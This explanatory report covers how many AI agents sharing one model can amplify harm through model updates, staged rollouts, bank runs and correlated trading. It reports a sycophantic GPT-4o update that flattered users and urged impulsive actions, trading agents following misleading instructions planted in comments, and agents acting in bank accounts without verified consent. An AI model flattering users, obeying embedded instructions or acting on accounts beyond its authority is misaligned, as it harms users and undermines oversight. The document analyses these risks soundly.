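A provider can also change a default setting without changing the model. For example, Anthropic made a more autonomous mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

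Some changes are accidental. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes faults that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. At first, the faults looked like normal variation.

Users may not notice smaller changes. Allouah and colleagues ran their shopping experiments in early August 2025 and again in late September. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had a stronger preference for the top row of the page in the second run, although its name had not changed.

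### The same shop before and after an update

While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version. Allouah's team reran part of its mock-shop experiment with the same products and prices, varying only the order of the listings.

The most popular office lamp changed from a TORCHSTAR to a SUNMORY, and the most popular toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The Fitbit Versa watch lost 25.1 percentage points of market share, a Kenmore washing machine 25.6, and an MROCO mouse pad 16.5.

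The update also changed which positions on the page were valuable. The published values imply that if all eight listings had been identical, the top row's share of choices would have risen from 48% to 64%. The share of a listing in the bottom right corner would have fallen from 16% to 10%, a loss of more than a third of its sales.

Suppose 10,000 agents on this model buy a fitness watch every day. The Versa's seller would suddenly lose about 2,510 orders a day without having changed the product or the price. It might blame a competitor or a fault on the website. If the watch's share fell from 35% to 10%, the price sensitivity that Allouah and colleagues measured implies that the seller would have to cut the price by about half to win it back.

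The sellers that gained those orders could run out of stock. If the shop awards badges based on sales, the badges would also move to these sellers and attract still more agents.

This was one update to a 2025 model, from a preview to a finished product, so other updates may have smaller effects. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites the result as early evidence that agents' preferences may be unstable, but notes that little research has still been done on how similar agents affect total demand.

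### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* puts ChatGPT's active users at 500 million. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it gave no advance notice.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. ChatGPT was mostly giving advice rather than acting for people, but many users could get the same bad advice on the same weekend.

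OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it went ahead because the users had responded well.

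A larger trial might not have helped, because it would still have measured whether people approved of the model. People tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, so the fault could have improved the results.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model gets before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user trials look good, and to announce even subtle updates.

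### Claude Code gets worse while its models stay the same

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes did not affect developers who connected their own programs directly to the same models.

| Date | Change | Reversed or fixed |
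|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | April 7 |
| March 26 | A bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour | April 10 |
| April 16 | A new instruction limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more | April 20 |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because the agent sometimes thought for so long that it seemed to have frozen. It told users about the change, and they could restore the old setting. Most kept the new default even after further reminders, so the change affected most of their agents at once.

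The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop for two of its models.

The causes were hard to find because the changes affected different groups of users on different dates. Together they looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce it at first. Two unrelated experiments also made the March 26 bug harder for the company's staff to notice. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use the public version, and to release changes gradually if they might make the agent less capable.

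### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on June 12 the company received an order to deny both models to all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

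The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

Agents set to use Fable were affected differently depending on the company that ran them. At GitLab, which hosts software projects, the chat agent returned errors until users chose another model by hand, according to the company's incident record *2026-06-13* (2026). Retrying didn't help because the model stayed unavailable for more than two weeks. Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, automatically moved all such agents to Claude Opus 4.8 with no downtime, according to its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*. In *[Bug] I select Fable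 in new Agent but get Composer instead*, a user of the programming tool Cursor complained of getting a different model from the one selected.

Agents that had shared a model on Friday afternoon soon differed, because some had stopped working and the others ran on at least two substitutes. If every company had used Cosmic's rule, which picks the best available model from the same provider, all the agents would have moved to Opus 4.8 together. That model would then have had to handle the extra work immediately.

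Cosmic's customers had to switch each agent back to Fable themselves, so agents that had been moved off it at the same time could return to it on different days or not at all.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the withdrawal to study how much the choice of model mattered. It tracked pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, from people using Claude Code. Fable scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, but Fable did not get more work done. The comparison covers the whole switch, including any differences in speed and usage limits. It also doesn't show whether the agents made the same choices, because two models can finish the same number of tasks while picking different designs or software packages.

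Fable also behaved differently after it returned because Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead.

Anthropic says it notifies users when this happens. But according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, Cursor has no separate indicator, and the switch can occur in the middle of an answer. A user who chose Fable may therefore be running an agent on two models without knowing it.

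### Fixed versions and notice periods

Many providers let developers request a specific version of a model, which engineers call pinning. A developer's agents then keep that version until the developer changes it. Pinning also spreads out the effects of an update, because developers switch versions on different dates.

Pinning a model is easy to get wrong. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a test of four programming agents in which the model for OpenAI's Codex was meant to be pinned, but the program was started without the necessary setting. Codex's records showed that it had used GPT-6.1 Sol.

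Pinning an agent to one model version protects it from unwanted changes, but the agent also misses fixes, and the provider has to keep old versions running. When the provider retires a version, all the developers who waited until the last day switch at the same time. Pinning doesn't freeze the software around the model, so it wouldn't have prevented the problems with Claude Code. It also doesn't help when a provider has to withdraw the pinned version.

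A notice period gives developers time to test a new version and sellers time to adjust their stock and listings. It also delays improvements, including fixes for known faults. The June 2026 order took effect immediately, so Anthropic couldn't give notice. Developers can prepare for such cases by testing a substitute model in advance.

### What a 5% release can miss

In a staged rollout, the provider gives the new version to a small share of users, checks the results, and then releases it to more. This works well for faults that affect each user separately, such as a bug that crashes the agent, but it can miss faults that depend on how many agents have changed.

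Suppose 1,000 agents book rooms every night at the Harbour and the Park, which have 550 rooms each. The old version of their model picks each hotel half the time. The new version picks the Harbour 90% of the time because its reviews are slightly better. If x is the share of agents on the new version,

Average number trying to book the Harbour = 500(1 − x) + 900x = 500 + 400x

The Harbour fills up once x passes 12.5%. The table gives averages and ignores variation from night to night.

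| Agents on the new version | Agents trying the Harbour | Turned away | Empty rooms at the Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 50 |
| 5% | 520 | 0 | 70 |
| 25% | 600 | 50 | 150 |
| 50% | 700 | 150 | 250 |
| All | 900 | 350 | 450 |

When 5% of agents run the new version, everyone gets a room. Users of the new version stay at the Harbour, which has slightly better reviews, 90% of the time, compared with 50% for everyone else. The test therefore favors a full release, but after that release the Harbour turns away 350 guests a night.

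Even in a larger trial, comparing users of the two versions can understate the harm from an update. When half the agents have changed, the Harbour turns away about 19% of the new version's users and 11% of the old version's, a difference of only 8 or 9 percentage points. Nobody had trouble getting a room before the rollout began, but both groups compete for the same rooms, so the update also hurts users of the old version.

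The pattern in the two-road experiment was even more misleading. Warning a few agents shortened the average trip, but warning all of them made it much longer.

Providers could catch such problems by testing a whole population of agents before release. For the two hotels, a provider would run 1,000 copies of the new version in a simulation with a limited number of rooms. This costs far more than testing one agent, and the provider of a general-purpose model may not know which hotels, roads or shops its customers' agents will share.

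As an easier step, Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or outside evaluators publish a profile of how each new version chooses, including its sensitivity to price and position. A hotel that knew the new version favored it 90% of the time could calculate the overflow itself. But a profile wouldn't predict what happens when agents react to one another, as the commuters did.

A slow rollout also gives other businesses time to adapt. If the Fitbit Versa's buyers had moved to the new model evenly over 28 days, its seller's daily orders would have fallen by about 90 each day instead of by 2,510 at once. The final loss would be the same, and users with identical requests could get different results during the rollout. Problems are also harder to trace when changes reach people at different times, as with Claude Code.

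### Repairing every agent at once

A provider can also repair a fault for all its users at once. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas hundreds of millions of people with a bad habit would each have had to unlearn it. Anthropic's new classifier likewise protected every copy of Fable 5 when the model returned.

These repairs don't reach agents pinned to a faulty version, or copies of open-weight models that people run on their own computers. A sudden repair can also disrupt businesses that had adapted to the fault, such as a seller that had ordered extra stock. And a repair doesn't undo what agents did while the fault lasted, such as placing orders or sending money.

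## AI agents and bank runs

A provider can sometimes repair a faulty model within a day, but a bank can fail sooner. In March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, which helped push it toward failure (Fu, Xu and Ren, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, 2026). Those people had to notice the news and decide what to do, whereas AI agents could watch a bank constantly and move money without waiting for their users. Agents on the same model might also all interpret the same news the same way.

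### How a healthy bank can fail

A bank lends out most of its deposits but lets customers withdraw their money at any time. This works as long as few withdraw at once. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that such a bank can have two equilibria, one in which people leave their money in and one in which they all rush to take it out.

Suppose ten people each deposit $100 and the bank lends out the whole $1,000. After a year the borrowers repay $1,200, so each depositor gets $120. Anyone can withdraw $100 early, but to pay it the bank has to sell loans for 80% of what it lent, so each withdrawal uses up $125 of loans. If w people withdraw early,

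Payment to each person who stays = 1.2 × (1,000 − 125w) / (10 − w)

| People who withdraw early | Each person who stays gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | $120 |
| 2 | $112.50 |
| 4 | $100 |
| 5 | $90 |
| 7 | $50 |
| 8 or more | Nothing |

If the other nine depositors stay, a depositor gets $120 by staying and $100 by leaving. If the other nine leave, the bank runs out of money after eight withdrawals, so a depositor who stays gets nothing, while one who leaves has an 80% chance of getting $100. Each depositor therefore does best by doing what the others do, even though the loans are equally sound in both cases.

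A depositor should withdraw if they expect more than four others to withdraw, and stay if they expect fewer than four.

### Panics and drains

A bank can lose deposits in a panic, when people withdraw because they expect others to, or in a drain, when people withdraw because another account pays more, and they would do so even if everyone else stayed.

A person with $10,000 in a checking account that pays 0.1% earns $10 a year. At 3.3% to 5%, the same money would earn $330 to $500. Banks profit because many people never switch to an account that pays more. Customers of three US banks, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Bank of America, keep about $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn nothing, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). Paying 3.3% on all of it would cost the banks about $53 billion a year.

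A bank can slow a drain of deposits by paying more interest on them, so a drain may hurt its profits well before it threatens its survival. Beliūnas (2026), in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking's cheapest money*, adds that most of the cash would move to other banks.

This kind of drain on bank deposits has already happened in China. Savers knew before 2013 that they could earn more outside their bank accounts, but many moved their money only when a fund called Yu'e Bao let them do it with one tap in an app they already had. According to *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium*, about a third or more of the population eventually used the fund, and banks' profit margins came under pressure.

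A fast drain of deposits can also set off a panic. Suppose five of the ten depositors in the example leave for a better rate before the loans come due. The other five now expect only $90 each, so they have a reason to leave even if they don't care about interest rates. If the same five had left as borrowers repaid their loans, the bank wouldn't have had to sell anything at a loss.

Bank deposits could drain faster if many agents run on the same model. In the mock shop, when products were identical, some agents nearly always chose the cheapest. If agents compared savings accounts the same way, a bank paying 4.51% could attract most of the money from one paying 4.50%, then lose it as soon as a third bank offered 4.52%.

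### The debate of autumn 2026

In late September 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, published *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* He suggested that Meta's assistant Muse and similar agents could soon automatically move household cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. If every household did this, Slok argued, banks could lose much of the cheap money they use to make loans, which would be a problem for the whole financial system. The Chinese news site 金融界 reports in *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026) that Slok named the financial technology company SoFi, which pays 4.5%, as one alternative.

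Despite the title, Slok mainly describes a drain of deposits rather than a run. His households would move their money to earn higher interest, which they would have reason to do even if nobody doubted their bank. Apollo also has a stake in the subject, since its credit funds compete with banks to make loans.

The trade newspaper American Banker published two replies within a week. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reported that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia would keep agents from moving everyone's money out of banks any time soon. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thought Slok might be premature, but not by much. The columnist Andy Mukherjee went further and wrote in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* (2026) that banks could no longer profit easily from customer inertia.

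In October, several of the largest US banks restricted agents' access to customer accounts, as described earlier. Banks can also offer to move customers' money into higher-paying products themselves. JPMorgan's Smart Cash tool is meant to move money automatically between customers' checking accounts and higher-paying products at the bank's own brokerage, according to PYMNTS. Customers earn more and JPMorgan keeps their business, but it gives up some of the profit from low-interest deposits.

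Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, spoke about agents and bank runs at a conference in Milan on November 16 (*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, 2026). He warned that agents could detect differences in interest rates or signals about a bank's stability and move money at once, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes" (quoted in Charles, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, 2026). Banks and regulators might then have no time to respond.

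Barr's warning is about what agents could do. It covers both drains and panics, since an agent could react to either kind of signal. The evidence about what agents do now is weaker. Major banks have found agents trying to act in customers' accounts and couldn't verify that the customers had agreed. This shows that some agents can already reach bank accounts, but not that they would all withdraw money at once.

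About 87% of respondents in the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* named AI as a major risk, according to *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), an article in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. That figure covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how many respondents expect agents to cause bank runs.

### Fifteen depositors on one model

Fu and colleagues tested how language models behave as depositors at a vulnerable bank. Their framework, FRAIL, simulates a bank for up to 12 rounds with 15 depositors, whose deposits total 15 units. The bank starts with 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets. Each unit of these assets pays 1.131 if the bank holds it to the end, but only 0.85 if the bank sells it early.

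A depositor who withdraws gets 1.00 per unit, while one who stays to the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank fails if it can't pay a withdrawal or if its remaining assets no longer cover what it owes. The second happens once depositors have withdrawn more than 8.48 units, or about 57% of all deposits. If the bank fails just past that point, those who stayed get about 0.84 each. At that payout, staying has the higher expected payoff for someone making a single, final decision if the chance of failure is below about 41%.

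In each round, every agent sees the bank's cash, its assets and the share of deposits withdrawn in the previous round. The agent then gives a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation uses that probability to determine at random whether the agent withdraws. Agents don't know how many rounds there are, and in the basic version they can't communicate or make agreements.

The researchers tested seven models in September 2026, with five runs each. All 15 depositors in a run used the same model. The bank failed in 77% of the basic runs, although it would have survived every time if everyone had stayed. The table shows how many of the five runs the bank survived without any commitments and with each of three ways for depositors to promise to stay.

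| Model | No commitments | Paid offers | Unpaid agreements | Depositor coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All runs survived | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |

Five runs are too few to rank the models precisely. A model whose bank failed all five times could still have a true survival rate of up to about 43%.

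The bank usually failed whether its finances were stronger or weaker. When the researchers gave it more cash and better-paying assets and retested four of the models, it survived 3 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 before. With weaker finances, it survived none.

The result did depend on whether one agent's early caution hurt the others. In a second game, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower, who defaulted 83% of the time. In a third, 15 backers decided whether to pledge money to a project, and funding failed only 23% of the time. Waiting did less harm in that game because a backer could still pledge later, whereas a depositor who withdraws forces the bank to sell assets at a loss.

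### Promises to stay

With paid offers, the bank promises extra money to depositors who commit to not withdrawing. With unpaid agreements, it asks depositors for the same commitment without offering money, and a depositor can cancel with one round's notice. In a coalition, depositors organize themselves. Joining locks a member's deposit, leaving takes three rounds, and a member who has left can't rejoin. Members can see how much the group has committed and can vote to announce the total to outsiders.

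Coalitions lowered the failure rate from 77% to 26% and the share of deposits withdrawn from 54% to 18%. Paid offers were the least effective. The bank made them sparingly because the promised payments add to what it owes. Depositors committed an average of 8.9 units under paid offers and 11.9 in coalitions.

Much of this protection follows from arithmetic. The bank becomes insolvent only after losing 8.48 of its 15 units, so it can't fail while depositors have locked up at least 6.52, unless it has also promised extra payments. Coalition members committed an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone, which is nearly enough to prevent failure whatever the other depositors do.

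Commitments also seemed to make depositors who hadn't committed less likely to withdraw. Uncommitted agents' average probability of withdrawing stayed near 20% per round with coalitions, but rose toward 53% without any commitments. One uncommitted agent on Claude Sonnet 5 put its chance of withdrawing at 5%, citing the large committed total and the lack of withdrawals.

Trials in which more than 45% of the money was committed within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when the share was 10% or less. But models that tend to stay may also commit sooner, so this comparison probably overstates the effect of the commitments.

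Banks already use a version of this promise in fixed-term deposits, which pay more interest to savers who agree not to withdraw their money for a set time.

### What the experiment shows about sameness

The 77% failure rate doesn't measure the effect of running many agents on one model, because the researchers report no mixed-model or human groups for comparison. All the depositors in each trial used the same model, but the bank might have failed just as often with fifteen depositors split across seven models.

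As with the warned commuters, the agents' average choice could cause the failure even if their choices were completely independent. An agent that reports a 10% chance of withdrawing in each round has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of leaving within 12 rounds. If each deposit were exactly one unit, the bank would fail about 90% of the time at that rate, and about 20% of the time at 5% per round.

However, the agents' reported probabilities of withdrawing rose as the basic runs went on, so they weren't just withdrawing at a constant rate. In the first round, nobody had withdrawn yet, so any withdrawals had to come from the model's own policy. After that, every agent saw the same figure for recent withdrawals, so agents could copy each other while also responding to a common signal. The instructions encouraged this by reminding agents that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk." Hiding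 the withdrawal figures or removing the reminder would help separate these causes.

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Ruaño and Rajan, 2026) uses language-model depositors to study directly how depositors copy one another. According to Fu and colleagues, the paper examines how social contagion leads to cascades of withdrawals. In this kind of herding, depositors withdraw because others do, so running some of them on another provider's model wouldn't necessarily stop it.

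The FRAIL results suggest that a bank's survival could depend heavily on which model its depositors use. For five of the seven models, all five basic runs ended the same way. The bank always survived when its depositors ran on DeepSeek and always failed when they ran on Claude, GLM or either GPT model.

A mixed group could therefore do better or worse than a group on one model. Seven depositors who never withdrew would be enough to save the bank, because the other eight could take out only about eight units. But DeepSeek's agents never saw many agents on other models withdraw, and they might have withdrawn too if they had. Their reluctance to withdraw may also have come from the low reasoning effort setting, which the researchers used because DeepSeek often failed to finish answering at its default setting. In the lending game, DeepSeek's borrower defaulted in all five basic runs.

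### What slows a run

Diamond and Dybvig proposed deposit insurance as a remedy. If the government guarantees each person in the ten-depositor example $100, nobody who stays can get less than someone who leaves, so depositors no longer have a reason to leave out of fear that others will. In the United States, insurance generally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. FRAIL did not include deposit insurance, so its results apply best to larger deposits, such as the money companies keep for their payrolls. Most of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the limit.

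Deposit insurance works against panics but not drains, because an insured saver still gains $320 or more a year by moving $10,000 to an account with a higher interest rate. An agent could also reduce the risk of panic by spreading a large balance over several banks, so that insurance covers all of it.

Limits on withdrawals can help too. If the bank in the example pays out only the first three requests and then stops until borrowers repay their loans, everyone who stays gets at least $107.14, so they have no reason to rush. However, anyone who urgently needs money has to wait. A limit that only slows withdrawals is weaker. FRAIL capped withdrawals at 3.75 units per round, so the bank could not become insolvent before the third round, but it usually failed anyway. A real bank could use the extra time to borrow from the central bank instead of selling assets at a loss.

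Agents make timing more important. If a bank announces that it will stop paying after a certain amount, the fastest agents get the money, just as the fastest agents got the clinic's appointments. A random delay would keep the bank's website working, but it wouldn't give any agent a reason to leave money in the bank.

Charles reports that Barr proposed strict identity checks, explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do. Consent checks would return the decision to the customer and slow a run to human speed. Many banks would need new systems for this. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026), Pape reported that two industry leaders think banks' fraud and identity controls weren't designed for software acting as the customer. According to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026), officials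 are also asking how banks can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

A consent check is less useful if all the agents give the same warning at the same time. Suppose the bank has 1,000 depositors in the same position as the ten in the example, so it is in danger if more than 400 leave. When every agent advises leaving, the bank survives if 30% of users approve but fails if half do.

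Depositors' inertia may be the least dependable protection against bank runs, because agents are useful partly for doing tasks that people put off. But people still have to connect an agent to their accounts and trust it with their savings. PYMNTS found that 37% of AI "power users" rely on AI as their main tool for managing money, though most bank customers are probably not power users.

### One reading of the same news

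Constant monitoring by AI agents shortens the time between news and withdrawals. A shared model can also make the agents more likely to misread that news in the same way.

Suppose a vague report about the bank appears, and each of the 1,000 agents has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the bank is failing and withdrawing its user's money. If their errors are independent, about 50 agents withdraw and the bank is fine. If they all run on one model and always make the same errors, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 withdraw.

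Adding a second model can make this worse. If the agents are split equally between two models, an error in either model makes 500 depositors withdraw, which is enough that withdrawing becomes the best choice for the rest. The table assumes that all agents on a model make the same error, that different models make independent errors, and that each model serves an equal share of depositors.

| Models in use | Share that leaves if one model errs | Chance that more than 40% leave |
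|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.1% |

Using a variety of models helps here only when no single model serves enough depositors to make the bank fail if they all withdraw. By one of the counts given earlier, ChatGPT had 46% of AI assistant users in May 2026. If an equal share of this bank's depositors relied on one model, withdrawals by that model's users alone could start a run, however many other models were in use.

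Different models may also make the same mistakes. Barr warned that in trading, a few models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The same could be true of agents that manage deposits. If so, the last two rows of the table are too optimistic.

Agents that interpret news the same way can also help a bank. If a regulator publishes figures showing that the bank is sound, agents running on the same model may all trust them and leave deposits there. The agents would need a way to check where the figures came from, because forged figures that convinced one agent could convince the others too.

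## AI financial advisers that sell at the same time

An investor who sells shares pushes the price down slightly for everyone else who owns them. If many AI advisers sell the same shares for their clients on the same day, the price can fall a long way even though nothing has changed at the company. Investors have caused such falls before by following the same rule or holding the same shares.

### Common selling in 1987 and 2007

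Large investors used portfolio insurance, a formula for selling shares as prices fell, to limit their losses. According to Kohli, investors were managing $60 billion to $90 billion of shares this way in October 1987, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling in that month's crash. Each round of sales could lower prices enough to trigger more selling under the formula.

Suppose a 1% fall makes investors sell enough to lower prices by another 0.5%. That fall leads to sales that lower prices by 0.25%, and so on, until the total reaches 2%. If each fall leads to another one k times as large, and k is less than 1,

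Total fall = initial fall / (1 − k)

At k = 0.8, a 1% fall becomes a 5% fall.

In August 2007, several funds that chose shares by computer held similar positions and cut them at the same time. When one fund sold, the others' shares lost value, which put pressure on those funds to sell too. AI advisers could likewise sell similar investments at the same time if they give clients similar portfolios and apply the same rules for limiting losses.

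### How alike trading models are

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 descriptions of a market. The descriptions varied the gap between a share's price and its estimated true value, the recent price trend, how much the price had been moving, and analysts' opinions. For each description, each model decided five times how much to buy or sell, and the researchers averaged the five answers.

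Any sensible trader would buy a share that costs $100 and is worth $120, so the researchers estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between price and value and subtracted that part of its trades. They then measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

Two models' remainders matched more closely when the models were more capable, as measured by general tests unrelated to finance. Coming from the same provider made no significant difference. Averaging over many models removed only about half the variance of a single model's remainder, because the models shared the other half.

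These results are less certain than they look. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they aren't independent observations. Weaker models may answer more erratically, which would lower their correlations even if their underlying tendencies were just as similar. The remainders also include sensible reactions to trends and analysts' opinions, so some of the agreement could reflect good judgment.

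Agreement among AI traders can be useful in a market. In a simulation by Ross and colleagues, language models traded a share alongside random traders while its true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The higher the proportion of language models among the traders, the closer the price stayed to the true value.

The result reversed when every agent read comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as with only random traders. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The misleading comments also told agents to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measures how readily models follow instructions in what they read.

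### A million advisers that act like two

Kohli simulates a market in which AI advisers manage clients' savings. Each adviser forms a view of 20 large American companies, proposes a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The simulated share prices are based on real returns from 1990 to 2022.

An adviser's view partly depends on the client's own circumstances, which account for a share h of its variance. The rest comes from the model. A share ρ of the model's part is common to every provider's models, and the remainder is specific to one provider. H is the probability that two advisers use the same provider. The average correlation between two advisers' views is then

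r = (1 − h)[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]

The clients' circumstances are unrelated, so only the model's part, 1 − h, can match. Within it, ρ always matches, and the rest matches only if both advisers use the same provider. With a very large number of advisers, the effective number of independent ones is 1/r:

Effective number = 1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Kohli assumes that h is 0.4, takes ρ = 0.48 from the share of variance that Ross and colleagues found to be common, and takes H = 0.66 from Statcounter's data. The correlation is then 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or about 0.49, so even a million advisers vary about as much as two independent ones.

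| Assumption changed | Effective number of advisers |
|---|---|
| One provider serves everyone (H = 1) | 1.7 |
| None, Kohli's main case (H = 0.66) | 2.0 |
| Providers divide the market as they did business spending in 2025 (H = 0.28) | 2.7 |
| No two advisers share a provider (H = 0) | 3.5 |
| Clients' circumstances matter twice as much (h = 0.8, H = 0.66) | 6.1 |

Even perfect diversity among providers raises the number only to 3.5, because different companies' models still have much in common. Making advice more personal would raise it more. But these figures depend on rough inputs. Statcounter's data doesn't cover investment advice, and nobody has measured h for real clients.

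### Shared views and shared risk rules

Kohli found that shared views weren't what made the whole market fall, even with only two effective advisers. If every adviser expects a bank's shares to do better than an oil company's, they all buy the bank's shares and sell the oil company's. This crowding within the market may move the two prices too far, but the advisers still have about as much money in shares as before. When Kohli made the advisers act more strongly on their views, the largest five-day moves they caused in single shares grew from 3.9% to 4.9%, while the largest falls they caused in the whole market stayed at around 1.9%.

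The market falls when advisers as a group reduce their clients' shareholdings, and in the simulation they do this mainly because of automatic risk rules. Half of the advisers have a volatility target, a limit on how much a client's portfolio should fluctuate. If the target is 10% a year and measured volatility rises to 20%, the adviser sells half of the client's shares. Three in ten advisers have a drawdown rule, which halves a client's shareholdings once the portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. All the advisers calculate risk from the same prices in the same way, so a shock can make many of them sell on the same day.

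This is a common trigger, but unlike a price cut at a hotel, it gets stronger when the advisers respond to it. Their sales lower prices and raise measured volatility, which can lead to more sales. In Kohli's simulation this feedback was weak. Even in a harsher version, where every adviser had a risk rule and prices fell in proportion to sales, k reached only about 0.06. Most of the damage came from the advisers' initial simultaneous sales.

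Kohli measured that damage by calculating how far the advisers' own trades lowered the market over five-day periods. In the worst 1% of periods, the fall was more than 0.62% if the advisers managed 1% of the market, 1.41% if they managed 5%, and 2.16% if they managed 15%. These falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by older automated advisers with the same views, which reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates.

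Putting all the advisers on one provider didn't make these falls larger, and slightly reduced them in some tests. This is because the simulated prices move with the square root of the difference between buying and selling. If a share's orders are balanced, one extra unit of sales lowers its price by one step. If shared views have already left one share with four units of net buying and another with four units of net selling, an extra unit of sales in each lowers the two prices by only about a quarter of a step on average. When Kohli made prices move in direct proportion to the difference instead, using one provider had no clear effect.

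Concentration matters when a fault affects only one provider. Kohli gave one provider's advisers false bad news for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of advisers, 0.67% when it served 40% and 0.19% when it served 10%. When the false news reached every provider, the market fell by between 1.2% and 1.3%, regardless of how the advisers were divided among providers.

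The damage also depends on how fast a crisis develops. Kohli replayed real market declines with AI advisers managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, the simulated market fell by about 40% without the advisers and by another 8.6 percentage points with them. In the slower decline of 2008, the advisers sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the market's lowest point was slightly higher than without them.

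### Which remedies reduce the selling

Kohli tested several remedies with the advisers managing 5% of the market. The table shows how each one changed the severe market-wide falls.

| Remedy | Change in severe falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% |
| Clients' circumstances matter twice as much | +6% |
| Random noise in each adviser's views | Up to +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
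| Cap on the advisers' combined trading | −35% |
| Varied risk rules | −52% |
| Slower trades, cap and varied rules together | −63% |
| All three, plus ten providers and more personal advice | −62% |

Using ten providers did not reduce simultaneous selling because every provider's advisers still applied the same risk rules. Adding random noise left those rules as synchronized as before and led advisers to trade up to 11 times as much as usual, which cost clients up to 2.3% a year.

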